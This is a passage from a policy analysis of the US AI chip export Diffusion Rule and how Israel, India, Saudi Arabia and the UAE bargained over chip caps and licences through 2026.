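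The deal gave the Commission the equal treatment it had asked for, since the chip terms apply to the EU as a whole. But those terms could turn out to be less generous than Tier 1. Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025) read the statement as suggesting that the United States would not export the chips until the EU had improved its safeguards. Under the Diffusion Rule, French and German companies had only needed to sign a certificate. Pablo Chavez, an American technology policy expert, warned that the new requirements could in effect bring back tiers, with access depending on whether Washington trusted a particular data centre. Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* quotes him as saying that "Tier 1 unity in headlines" could work like Tier 2 in practice.

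That had not happened by November 2026, when BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. BIS added licence requirements for chips going to five more countries, none of them in Europe, according to Morrison Foerster. It also began requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre, in Europe or elsewhere, that rents significant computing power to Chinese companies.

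## Israel and India, two partners surprised to be in Tier 2

Nvidia and Intel develop chips in Israel, and India had a formal partnership with the United States on critical and emerging technology, but BIS gave both countries the same cap on AI chips as Yemen. Unlike Poland, which could count on the European Commission to argue alongside it, Israel and India had to make their own case in Washington. Both had reason to expect a sympathetic hearing, as the Carnegie Endowment described them as natural allies of the Trump administration.

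### The first reactions

Calcalist's *Israel faces AI crisis under new US export regulations*, published on the day of the announcement, warned that the rule "could effectively wipe out AI activity in Israel". Unnamed industry sources told the newspaper that every AI processor sent to Israel would need separate approval. They were wrong about most buyers, because orders of up to 1,700 advanced GPUs needed no licence, as technology lawyer Yair Geva pointed out the next day in Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* He said most orders from universities, health organisations and technology companies were smaller than that.

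Israeli officials worried more about the country's standing and its defence. Orit Farkash-Hacohen, who chairs the innovation committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, told an emergency committee meeting that Washington was signalling that Israel was "not aligned with its vision for AI". Elad Dvir, the head of AI at the defence ministry, said the ministry was buying chips early, before it had to tell the Americans what they were for. He expected the restrictions to mostly affect the defence industries and thought Israel was "moving away from defense independence", according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*.

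Business leaders at the same meeting criticized their own government more than Biden's. Daniel Schreiber, who runs the insurance company Lemonade, said Israel had not kept pace with AI and had a "weak starting point". The venture investor Michael Eisenberg complained of "government ineptitude", according to Ynet's *Left out of the future*.

Indian officials were calmer in public. *Consulting industry for developing GPU, says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (Das Gupta, 2025) reported that the IT minister was asking companies about designing an Indian GPU. An Indian GPU could not have helped much under the cap, which ran to the end of 2027, because Vaishnaw expected India's first chip fabrication plant to open only around then. *Trump, Biden moves steer India's AI policy* (Das, 2025) reported that the IT ministry was looking to diplomacy to address the immediate risk. Abhishek Singh, who ran the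 government's AI programme, later confirmed in an interview with Grover (*In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*) that India was negotiating with Washington.

Indian industry leaders were blunter. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, called Tier 1 "18 so-called friendly countries" and said that Indian companies had already taken their concerns to the IT ministry, India Seatrade News reported. Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the technology company HCL, said the restrictions would bring back "the old licensing regime to haunt us again", according to Digital Terminal's *Navigating AI export controls*.

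### Israel would probably have reached its cap in 2027

The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that funds research, was planning a supercomputer with 1,000 GPUs for universities and companies. Globes listed it among the projects the rule might affect, but 1,000 H200s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, well below the 26.9 million that one buyer could import each year without a licence. Nvidia's newer GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000, according to figures Anthropic gave BIS, so 1,000 of them would have exceeded the annual limit. The authority could have stayed within it by ordering half in one year and half in the next.

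Nvidia had much larger plans in Israel, where its research centre grew out of Mellanox, a networking company it had bought. Two days after the rule came out, The Jewish Press (2025) reported on a half-billion-dollar Nvidia server farm there. At $23,000 per H100, that sum would buy about 21,700 GPUs, less than half of Israel's cap, even if Nvidia spent nothing on the building. As an American company, Nvidia could have applied for universal validated status, which would have taken its chips out of the national count. But it could then have kept only 7% of its AI computing power in Israel, an awkward limit for a company with so much of its research there. Globes expected Nvidia to get an exemption quickly.

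The incentives the rule gave American cloud companies were a bigger threat to Israel than the cap. Those companies could build freely in Tier 1, so Israel risked losing data centres to Germany or Spain long before it reached the cap. Globes also reported that government ministries feared Israeli entrepreneurs would start their AI companies abroad.

Israel's later purchases suggest roughly when the cap would have mattered. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that four companies would install more than 200,000 of its Blackwell and Rubin GPUs in Israel by 2030. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) reports an estimate that this would multiply the number of GPUs used for local AI by 20, which implies that Israel had about 10,000. Even if all 10,000 were GB200s imported since 2025, they would have used only half of the basic cap.

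But one of the four companies, SDS, expected 30,240 Rubin GPUs in 2027. If a Rubin chip is only as powerful as a GB200, that delivery alone would have totaled 1.2 billion TPP and exceeded the basic cap of 790 million by about 50%. SDS belongs to Yossi Sheinfeld, whose engineering company was already interested in building an AI server farm in January 2025, when Globes warned that the rule might impede it.

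SDS could have applied for national validated status, which would have allowed it more than 5 billion TPP in 2027. The other three companies, Crusoe, Nebius and Highrise AI, could have applied for universal status because they are American, Dutch and Canadian respectively. Israel could therefore have had most of these chips under the Diffusion Rule, but only if BIS had approved the companies quickly enough for Nvidia to keep their place in the queue. Nvidia typically sells its chips two years ahead.

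### India's public programme fitted under the cap, but its private plans did not

The Indian government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, had a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) and aimed to provide 10,000 GPUs for Indian researchers and companies. Grover (2025), in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India*, concluded that a cap of 50,000 GPUs would not affect this initial plan. By the end of January, the mission's range was 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs, according to Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025). The upper figure would have used 36% of the cap.

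The mission might have used even less of the cap, because the government was getting its GPUs through private cloud companies, each of which could have imported about 1,700 a year outside the cap. Ten companies could have imported 17,000 in a year. But the mission later grew, and by the end of 2025 the government put the total at more than 38,000 GPUs, though these included several makes of chip and some that were already in the country.

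India also had a larger private market than Poland or Israel. Hsiao, writing for the Taiwanese news service DIGITIMES in January 2025, put India's existing stock at about 25,000 advanced GPUs. These did not count towards the cap, so India could have tripled its stock before reaching the limit. The economist Ajay Shah took comfort from this kind of comparison, arguing in *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected* that the limits were large relative to India's current use.

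That is reasonable for 2025 but takes little account of Indian companies' plans. The conglomerate Reliance intended to build a one-gigawatt AI data centre with Nvidia in Jamnagar, Gujarat, and Tata had its own large project with Nvidia. Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission* named both as projects that might suffer. Globes estimated the Israeli orders at 200,000 GPUs drawing 450 to 500 megawatts, which suggests that a gigawatt could power at least 400,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. Their total TPP would be about 20 times the basic cap.

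| Project | Chips | Share of the basic cap |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Authority supercomputer, Israel | 1,000 (as H200s) | 2% |
| Nvidia server farm, Israel | at most 21,700 (as H100s) | 43% |
| SDS deliveries in 2027, Israel | 30,240 (as GB200s) | 153% |
| IndiaAI Mission, original plan | 10,000 (as H200s) | 20% |
| IndiaAI Mission, upper figure in January 2025 | 18,000 (as H200s) | 36% |
| Reliance data centre at full size, India | about 400,000 (as GB200s) | about 2,000% |

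Reliance would have needed national validated status to come close to its plan. Takshashila Institution noted that the 2027 allowance of 320,000 GPUs would permit a cluster three times the size of Colossus, the 100,000-GPU supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI. But that allowance is measured in H100s. It equals about 127,000 GB200s, enough to fill roughly 300 megawatts. Reliance could have built an enormous data centre by the end of 2027, but it would have been less than a third the size of the one it planned.

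People who followed the Indian market expected India to reach the basic cap early. At a technology summit in April, an executive of an American chip company predicted that India would soon exceed 50,000 GPUs, according to a summary of the discussion by Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie's analysts in Washington also thought India was "likely to hit the cap quickly", while most other countries would have enough. The executive had an interest in saying so, but the size of the private plans makes the prediction credible. India could plausibly have reached the basic cap in 2026, a year before Israel.

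### Doubts about exports to China and Russia

BIS did not publish its reasons for placing either country in Tier 2. The Israeli press blamed the lack of a law to stop sensitive technology from leaking to China. Washington had been asking Israel for one since 2021. Israel's previous government had agreed with the United States to set up a forum on strategic technology, and in return Israel would consider ways to prevent leaks. That government fell before the process was finished, and its successor did not make it a high priority. Farkash-Hacohen had helped to start the process as science minister.

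The economy ministry came close to accepting the criticism. It responded to the Diffusion Rule by saying it was working with industry on "legislative tools that will meet current US standards". By May 2025 American officials had made more specific demands. According to Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon*, they wanted Israel to control exports to China by a wider range of technology companies, and to supervise foreign investment more strictly, especially from China. Israel's control list at the time covered only defence products and fintech services.

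This explanation fits what BIS wrote about diversion better than anything Washington told Poland does. But BIS never confirmed it, and a weak export law does not prove that chips were being diverted. Carnegie's analysts thought Israel posed a low smuggling risk and recommended moving it to the favoured group.

India belonged to three of the four main multilateral export-control regimes, in which governments agree on common lists of sensitive goods, while Israel belonged to none but followed many of their rules. If the tiers had depended on membership, India should have ranked above Israel. BIS had also placed India in Country Group A:5, its list of close partners, in 2018.

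The doubts about India concerned Russia. Hsiao noted that the chip controls had raised questions about India's ties with both Washington and Moscow, and the Takshashila Institution discussed the risk that chips might be re-exported from India to Russia. India's membership of the export control regimes did not fully answer this concern, because a company from a country with good export laws can still sell to a prohibited buyer. Delivery records and inspections would have addressed it better than a cap.

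*Computational Resource Control*, a brief from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, concluded that Tier 2 countries would have to align their export policies with Washington's to get more computing power. That was difficult for both Israel and India. Israel would have had to restrict some of its technology companies' business with China. For India, trade with Russia was a much bigger issue than chips, and Washington eventually used tariffs to put pressure on India over it.

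### Netanyahu asked for a waiver, and Modi negotiated a wider deal

In Washington on 7 February 2025, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, for a waiver exempting Israel from the rule. Lutnick made no promises, and a senior administration official told Axios that "we can't start making exceptions right now" (*Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver*, 2025). Netanyahu was more optimistic when asked about removing Israel from the restricted list, saying, "They plan doing it."

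Netanyahu's request for an exemption relied on Israel's value as an ally, but it did not address the American complaint about technology leaks. An exemption would also have been awkward for Washington, because Poland and Switzerland could have asked for one too. Globes thought the choice of Lutnick for the conversation was a bad sign. Netanyahu had met Trump on the same trip, and the chip rule had not come up.

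Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited the White House six days after Netanyahu met Lutnick. In their joint statement of 13 February, Trump and Modi launched a technology initiative called TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology). They promised a plan by the end of the year for building large-scale AI infrastructure in India with American technology. They also agreed to cooperate on access to AI processors while protecting the technology. The statement did not mention the Diffusion Rule or promise India a place in Tier 1.

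Indian officials could still use TRUST to present the rule as an obstacle to the administration's own policy, whereas Netanyahu was asking for a favour. At the April summit, which the Indian foreign ministry co-hosted, the prevailing view was that the rule would make it harder for American companies to build AI infrastructure and develop AI models in India. Trump had endorsed both goals in February.

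The drawback of India's method was that making chips part of a wider negotiation let Washington ask for unrelated concessions. Carnegie's analysts suggested lower trade barriers and a switch from Russian to American oil and gas, as well as action against chip smuggling. The timing was also poor, since the plan for AI infrastructure was due seven months after companies had to start complying with the caps.

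Microsoft had asked the administration to stop treating Israel and India as second-tier partners, but neither country had secured an exemption by 13 May, when BIS announced that it would drop the rule. Israel's National Security Council, finance ministry and economy ministry were all talking to the Americans, with none clearly in charge, and a senior source told Globes that Washington was "not very open to talks with Israel on the matter".

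### Chips without promotion

Bezalel Smotrich, Israel's finance minister, praised the Trump administration for changing its policy on chip exports and said the change would help Israel remain "a key economic partner", according to Israel National News. But Globes expected Washington to replace the caps with bilateral agreements and feared that Israel would have to wait behind a hundred other countries. That fear was reasonable in May 2025 but proved unfounded, because BIS stopped enforcing the caps before it had a replacement, so Israeli and Indian companies could keep buying chips as they had before January. In November 2026, BIS issued new licence requirements for five countries. Neither Israel nor India was among them, according to Morrison Foerster.

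Israel also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that aims to secure supplies of chips, energy and critical minerals and to reduce dependence on China. On 16 November 2026 it signed the group's San Francisco Declaration, which Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) describes as an effort to secure AI infrastructure, protect sensitive technologies and reduce reliance on foreign supply chains. Those aims do not guarantee a supply of GPUs, so Calcalist probably overstated what Israel received when it reported that membership "secures access to advanced chips". Calcalist also linked membership to Nvidia's plans for a large campus in Kiryat Tivon, in northern Israel. India signed the declaration too, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026), so it gave Israel no special status.

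Israel lost ground in one respect in July 2026, when BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into its group of close partners, which included India but not Israel. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirates would be the only country in the group outside the multilateral export-control regimes. Admitting the Emirates meant that Washington could no longer treat membership of those regimes as a strict condition, which had been the simplest explanation for Israel's absence.

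For AI chips, the Emirati promotion mostly let approved buyers catch up with Israeli companies, which had not needed the licences required of companies in the Emirates since 2023. Israel remained at a disadvantage for some military and dual-use goods. Its AI companies had a more immediate problem at home, where the electricity regulator stopped issuing licences to data-centre developers in July 2026 and had not resumed by the end of November.

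India's wider negotiations were much rougher. In August 2025 Trump added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was importing Russian oil, taking the overall rate to 50%. He suspended the added tariff in February 2026 as part of a framework for a trade agreement, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump lowers IEEPA based tariffs on India and announces framework* (2026). In the framework, the two governments also promised to "significantly increase trade in technology products", including GPUs and other data-centre goods, according to the Press Information Bureau's *United States India Joint Statement* (2026). India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American products over five years, including coal, aircraft and technology.

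The GPU clause set no quantity and created no new exemption. India did not need an exemption because BIS was not enforcing the caps, so the clause was closer to a sales promise for American companies than to a concession by Washington, though it gave Indian buyers some political reassurance. The full trade agreement remained unfinished. Atlantic Council's *What it will take for the US and India* (2026) attributed the repeated failures to disputes over tariffs and market access. The two sides were still negotiating in mid-November, according to Outlook India's *A Tariff Advantage, Not Yet A Trade Deal* (2026).

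In October 2025, Google announced that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast (Aryan, 2026, *India, US to ramp up trade in GPUs and data centre infrastructure*). Under the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit, Google would have needed roughly 14 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide to run a site of that size in India.

By July 2026 Indian buyers faced a different obstacle in Nvidia's stricter customer vetting, which followed concerns about smuggling through other Asian countries. Analysts quoted in Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access* expected Indian cloud companies to face longer waits and more paperwork, with start-ups likely to struggle most with the checks.

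## How Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bargained for chips

Companies in Poland, Israel and India could buy advanced AI chips without a licence before the Diffusion Rule, and could do so again once BIS stopped enforcing it. Companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed a licence since 2023 and still needed one after May 2025. Even without the rule, the two Gulf states therefore had to persuade the US government to approve sales, and they had far more money to offer than most other Tier 2 countries.

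### G42's break with China

The most important Emirati buyer was G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. American officials distrusted G42 because it had worked closely with Huawei and other Chinese companies. According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, American officials had evaluated G42 for the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements.

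G42 sided with the United States in late 2023. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) reported that the company would phase out its Huawei hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Under the deal, G42 moved work onto Microsoft's cloud and let Microsoft audit how it used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft referred to a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments. The US government was not formally a party to the deal, but senior American officials publicly endorsed it, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*.

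G42 also designed its Emirati data centres to reassure the US government. It used only Western hardware and barred Chinese nationals from working there. It kept the computing equipment physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems so that an intruder could not easily get from one to the other. It monitored the machines for sudden changes in use, which might mean a customer was training a very large model. These measures helped G42 get licences for Nvidia chips under Biden, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

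In October 2024, the press reported that Biden administration officials were discussing caps on chip sales to the Gulf. G42 had by then been dealing with US chip export controls for a year. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told reporters in Dubai, "I don't think it's anything new", and said there was a reason for export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *UAE AI Firm’s CEO Shrugs Off Possible Cap on Nvidia Chip Sales* (2024). NBC Washington's *The UAE can guarantee the ‘safety and the security' of U.S.-made chips* reported that he told CNBC the same day that the Emirates could guarantee the chips' safety. The month before, he and Sheikh Tahnoon had accompanied the Emirati president to Washington, where the United States named the country a Major Defense Partner, a status it had previously given only to India.

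Xiao's calm made sense because G42 already needed American permission for every large chip purchase. A cap would have changed the number of chips it could buy more than the approval process. Complaining in public would also have drawn attention to the company's history with China.

### What the rule would have changed in the Gulf

The Diffusion Rule was an improvement for small buyers in the Gulf. A university in Riyadh that had needed a licence since 2023 could have bought about 1,700 advanced GPUs a year without one.

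The caps were a serious problem for anyone planning a huge data centre. A country's basic cap would have covered only about 19,750 of Nvidia's GB200s. Estimates of how many GB200s a gigawatt can run vary from about 350,000 to 500,000, so the cap would have filled a data centre of 40 to 56 megawatts. The campus that the Emirates announced in May 2025 was to reach five gigawatts, roughly a hundred times as much.

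Validated status would have helped, but not enough for a five-gigawatt campus. G42, like Reliance in India, could have filled only about 300 megawatts with chips by 2027 as a national validated end user. American companies would have needed a combined total of about 57 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide to fill four gigawatts of the campus under the 7% limit.

Some observers still thought the Gulf could gain from the rule. In *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (Pasquali, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that the rule turned Microsoft's deal with G42 into a general framework and at least tried to clarify a confusing process. The article also mentioned an agreement between Google and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund as a second model. Winter-Levy added that Washington might use the rule to extract geopolitical concessions.

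His comparison suited G42 much better than Saudi companies. G42 had already replaced its Chinese equipment and built the secure data centres, so a rule that rewarded such measures might have given it a lead over its neighbours. Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, did not exist until May 2025.

### The investment pledges and Trump's Gulf tour

The Gulf states did most of their bargaining in private. Sheikh Tahnoon visited the White House in March 2025, and he and G42 executives returned to Washington repeatedly that year to see Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. The Gulf states could offer investment on a scale that Poland and Switzerland could not. The Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, more than twice their annual economic output. Saudi Arabia's wider deal with Washington came to $600 billion.

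Pledges this large are hard to verify, and a government can count investments it would have made anyway. But the licence requirement let American officials press for the money by holding back chips until it arrived.

Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates in May 2025. As the tour began, BIS announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule. The Saudi deals centred on Humain, a company the kingdom had launched that month with backing from its sovereign wealth fund, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 advanced chips for a 500-megawatt Humain data centre, though they would have used at most about a tenth of that power. AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Amazon and Humain said they would put more than $5 billion into an "AI zone", according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*.

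The Emirati plan was much bigger. G42 would build the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, would involve Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The Commerce Department announced the campus's size in gigawatts but not the number of chips. Press reports said Washington would let the Emirates buy 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with one fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. At that rate, the campus would have taken five years to reach the 2.5 million chips that Just Security estimated it could hold.

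The deals still needed the Commerce Department's approval under guidance BIS issued the same week, a department official told Axios. The Gulf states had the president's public support for their plans, but they now had to get licences from a bureaucracy that included many people who distrusted them.

### Half a million chips a year in the headlines, 35,000 in the licence

In September 2025 G42 was negotiating with American tenants for the campus but had signed none, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Talks with Google and Microsoft were furthest along. G42 was also talking to AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about supplying chips. Those talks might have got it better terms from Nvidia, but all three suppliers are American, so their most advanced chips were subject to the same export controls.

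In October the US government approved the first large exports to the Emirates under the new arrangement, but only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the Emirates had agreed to make matching investments in the United States. G42 had to wait, although it told Semafor that it had built its security framework to "meet and exceed license conditions". Its compliance also weakened its bargaining position, because it had few improvements left to offer. Rachel Ziemba, a political risk analyst, suggested that the administration might simply have lacked staff time. She thought the Saudi deals were "stalling even more".

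The US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting Washington. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026).

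| What the number refers to | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|
| All buyers in the Emirates, as reported in May 2025 | 500,000 a year |
| G42's share of that total | 100,000 a year |
| Humain's first order, May 2025 | 18,000 |
| Humain's plan, November 2025 | 600,000 over three years |
| US approval for G42, November 2025 | up to 35,000 |
| US approval for Humain, November 2025 | up to 35,000 |

G42 had thus received about a third of one year's expected share, and Humain about 6% of what it wanted over three years. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) called the sale modest beside the roughly 500,000 chips that a gigawatt requires, but argued that it set a legal precedent for much larger sales. He also wanted the department to publish its security requirements and set a timetable for deliveries. Chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so those delayed a year by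 licensing are worth less to the buyer when they arrive.

Trump's officials had dropped the caps six months earlier, but G42's own approval was still about the size that Biden's Diffusion Rule had envisaged for a trusted foreign company. At the GB200's rating of 40,000 TPP, 35,000 chips come to 1.4 billion TPP, which is well above the basic cap for a whole country but below the 1.58 billion that one national validated end user could have had by the end of 2025. The GB300 is faster, so the true total was probably higher, though the allowance would have kept rising every quarter until 2027. BIS might never have given G42 validated end user status, given the suspicions about China.

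Deliveries were also slow. By July 2026 only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025. In January Xiao said that the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online. That is two to three times the power 35,000 chips could use, so he was presumably including chips owned by American companies.

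In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system for its Emirati clusters. The system would let American officials check that nobody was using the clusters in breach of export rules. Helberg called it "unprecedented" and said other countries in Pax Silica, the American-led technology group, might adopt it.

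### The Emirates' promotion in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, its list of close partners. In the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS cited the country's investments in the United States, its export controls and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by TNW.

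The rule also removed the Emirates from two groups of countries that face extra restrictions because of concerns about missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Emirati buyers had needed licences for AI chips since 2023 because the country was in the missile group, D:4. Its removal from the two groups made several licence exceptions available. For example, an American company could now take a drone covered by missile controls to a defence trade show in the Emirates without a licence. BIS also lifted restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes.

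The change was narrower for AI chips. The Emirates' removal from export-control Country Group D:4 would normally have ended the licence requirement, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept it for every buyer in the Emirates that was not on a new list.

| Buyer in the Emirates | Can it import advanced AI chips without a licence? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes |
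| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including other state-owned ones | No, but they can apply to join the list |

The government promised to decide applications to join the list within 30 days. The Diffusion Rule had set no such deadline for national validated end users. The new rule also dropped the Diffusion Rule's percentage limit on how much of their computing power the eight American companies could put in the Emirates.

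BIS kept the requirement by relying on the worldwide licence requirement in the Diffusion Rule, which it had refused to enforce almost everywhere for 14 months but had not yet repealed, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). BIS classified the new rule as not significant and expected about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which would save $950 in paperwork.

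Just Security described the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That description is close to accurate for G42 until April 2027, since the rule does not limit how many chips the company can buy, but it does not fit the country as a whole. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) concluded that the rule "does not generally ease" exports of advanced computing products to the Emirates.

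G42 and Core42 can stay on the list after 6 April 2027 if they "become U.S. companies" by then. Otherwise they have to apply again. The rule does not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis points out, and a company could satisfy it in very different ways, such as setting up an American parent company or finding American owners. By September 2026 G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW. G42 declined to comment.

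TNW argued that American ownership was attractive because it was the only arrangement that would not need renewing. It would be more secure than a nine-month exemption, which is too short for planning a five-gigawatt campus. But BIS could also change the list for American companies at any time. And if G42 does sell a majority stake, Sheikh Tahnoon will give up control of the company that was supposed to make the Emirates an AI power in its own right.

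### Whether China could use the chips

Many in Washington doubted that the Gulf states would ever fully side with the United States. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Axios in May 2025 that they would always be "hedging their bets". The Emirates had kept both military and commercial ties with China.

Senate Banking Democrats cite an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that American intelligence had found G42 supplying technology that China used to improve its missiles. They also say that G42 may have disguised its links with Beijing by moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. The Democrats' report is partisan and relies on press accounts, and the underlying intelligence is not public. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties with China.

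Smuggling large numbers of chips out of the Abu Dhabi campus would be difficult, because American companies would own most of them and officials would know where they were supposed to be. Chinese remote access to the chips was a more realistic danger. Just Security argued that the July rule made such access easier, because Washington had restricted it through conditions in the export licences, which G42 no longer needed.

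BIS said that being on the list did not override its controls on particular users and uses. According to Covington, exporters still needed a licence if they knew that a Chinese company would use the chips to train AI for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But the critics had found a real gap, because this restriction would probably not have covered a Chinese technology company that rented chips to train an ordinary commercial model.

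BIS largely closed this gap four months later with its new licence requirement for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 300 GB200s. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future shipments. Enforcement still depends on someone knowing who the customer is, and a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary. G42's monitoring system would help detect this if G42 kept it running after its licence conditions lapsed.

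*US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected criticism of the July rule, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" and arguing that the change would strengthen AI security. At a business event, he stressed the need for a "verified" system of controls, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. Verification is a good answer to the worry about China, but someone outside the company has to do it. The rule's critics in Just Security thought the United States now had less legal authority to do so in the Gulf.

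### Whether the chips should have stayed in America

Other critics worried more about where the data centres would be than about who might break into them. An unnamed administration official suggested that the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 might be in the Emirates. Goodrich compared this with the flat-screen and solar-panel industries, which had moved abroad because foreign governments subsidised them. He asked how much control the United States would have over servers "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". Just Security added that companies able to build in the Gulf would lobby less for faster permits and more electricity at home.

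Supporters replied that American companies would use most of the chips. Soliman argued that the United States needed capacity abroad as well as at home to outbuild China. G42 promised to match in the United States whatever it built in the Emirates, a promise Xiao repeated in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Chips were scarce, however, and one installed in Abu Dhabi was not available for a data centre in Texas. Matching investment would have provided money and buildings but could not have increased Nvidia's output in the short term.

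The administration also argued that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not, but Huawei had too few chips for that. The higher estimate cited by Just Security put Huawei's 2025 output at about 400,000 Ascend chips. The deal under discussion for the Emirates alone was for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, which were also more powerful.

### The stake in World Liberty Financial

In January 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to pay half a billion dollars for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that Trump and his sons had founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The parties signed the deal four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration and did not announce it. Senate Banking Democrats, citing that report, say that at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front and at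 least $31 million to Witkoff's family. Xiao and G42's general counsel later joined World Liberty's board.

In a second transaction in 2025, MGX used a World Liberty cryptocurrency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. When BIS promised in a July 2026 rule to look favourably on MGX's licence applications, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

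The Senate Democrats list ten decisions that benefited the Emirates, including the end of the Diffusion Rule and the approval for G42, and write that these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Helberg rejected the suggestion at the February hearing. He said it assumed the Emirates had received technology they could not otherwise have had, whereas the United States wanted to export AI chips. No investigation has found that anyone acted improperly.

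The order of events is suggestive but proves little. G42 waited ten months after the reported purchase for its first approval under Trump, and Humain, which had no reported part in the purchase, received an identical one on the same day. The Emirates had also promised investment and supported the war against Iran, either of which could explain much of Washington's generosity. But only the Emirates got the July promotion, and the favourable treatment of MGX was unusually specific. Helberg's answer does not resolve this, because an administration can want to export chips in general and still favour one buyer. The president's family had a financial relationship with the man whose company was applying for licences, which was a conflict of interest whether or not it affected any decision.

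### War and slow progress

By the time the Emirates got almost everything it had asked for, the Gulf had become a much riskier place to build. Just Security reported in July that Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates early in the war, and that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March 2026. Iran also threatened the Stargate campus.

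Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the Emirates took about 22 months, slightly less than in the United States. The same article estimated that a data centre in the Emirates would probably earn less than one in the United States if the war delayed construction by six months, raised building costs by 10% and added annual insurance costs of 0.5% of the investment. It called these assumptions relatively conservative. Satellite images showed that work on the Stargate site was continuing.

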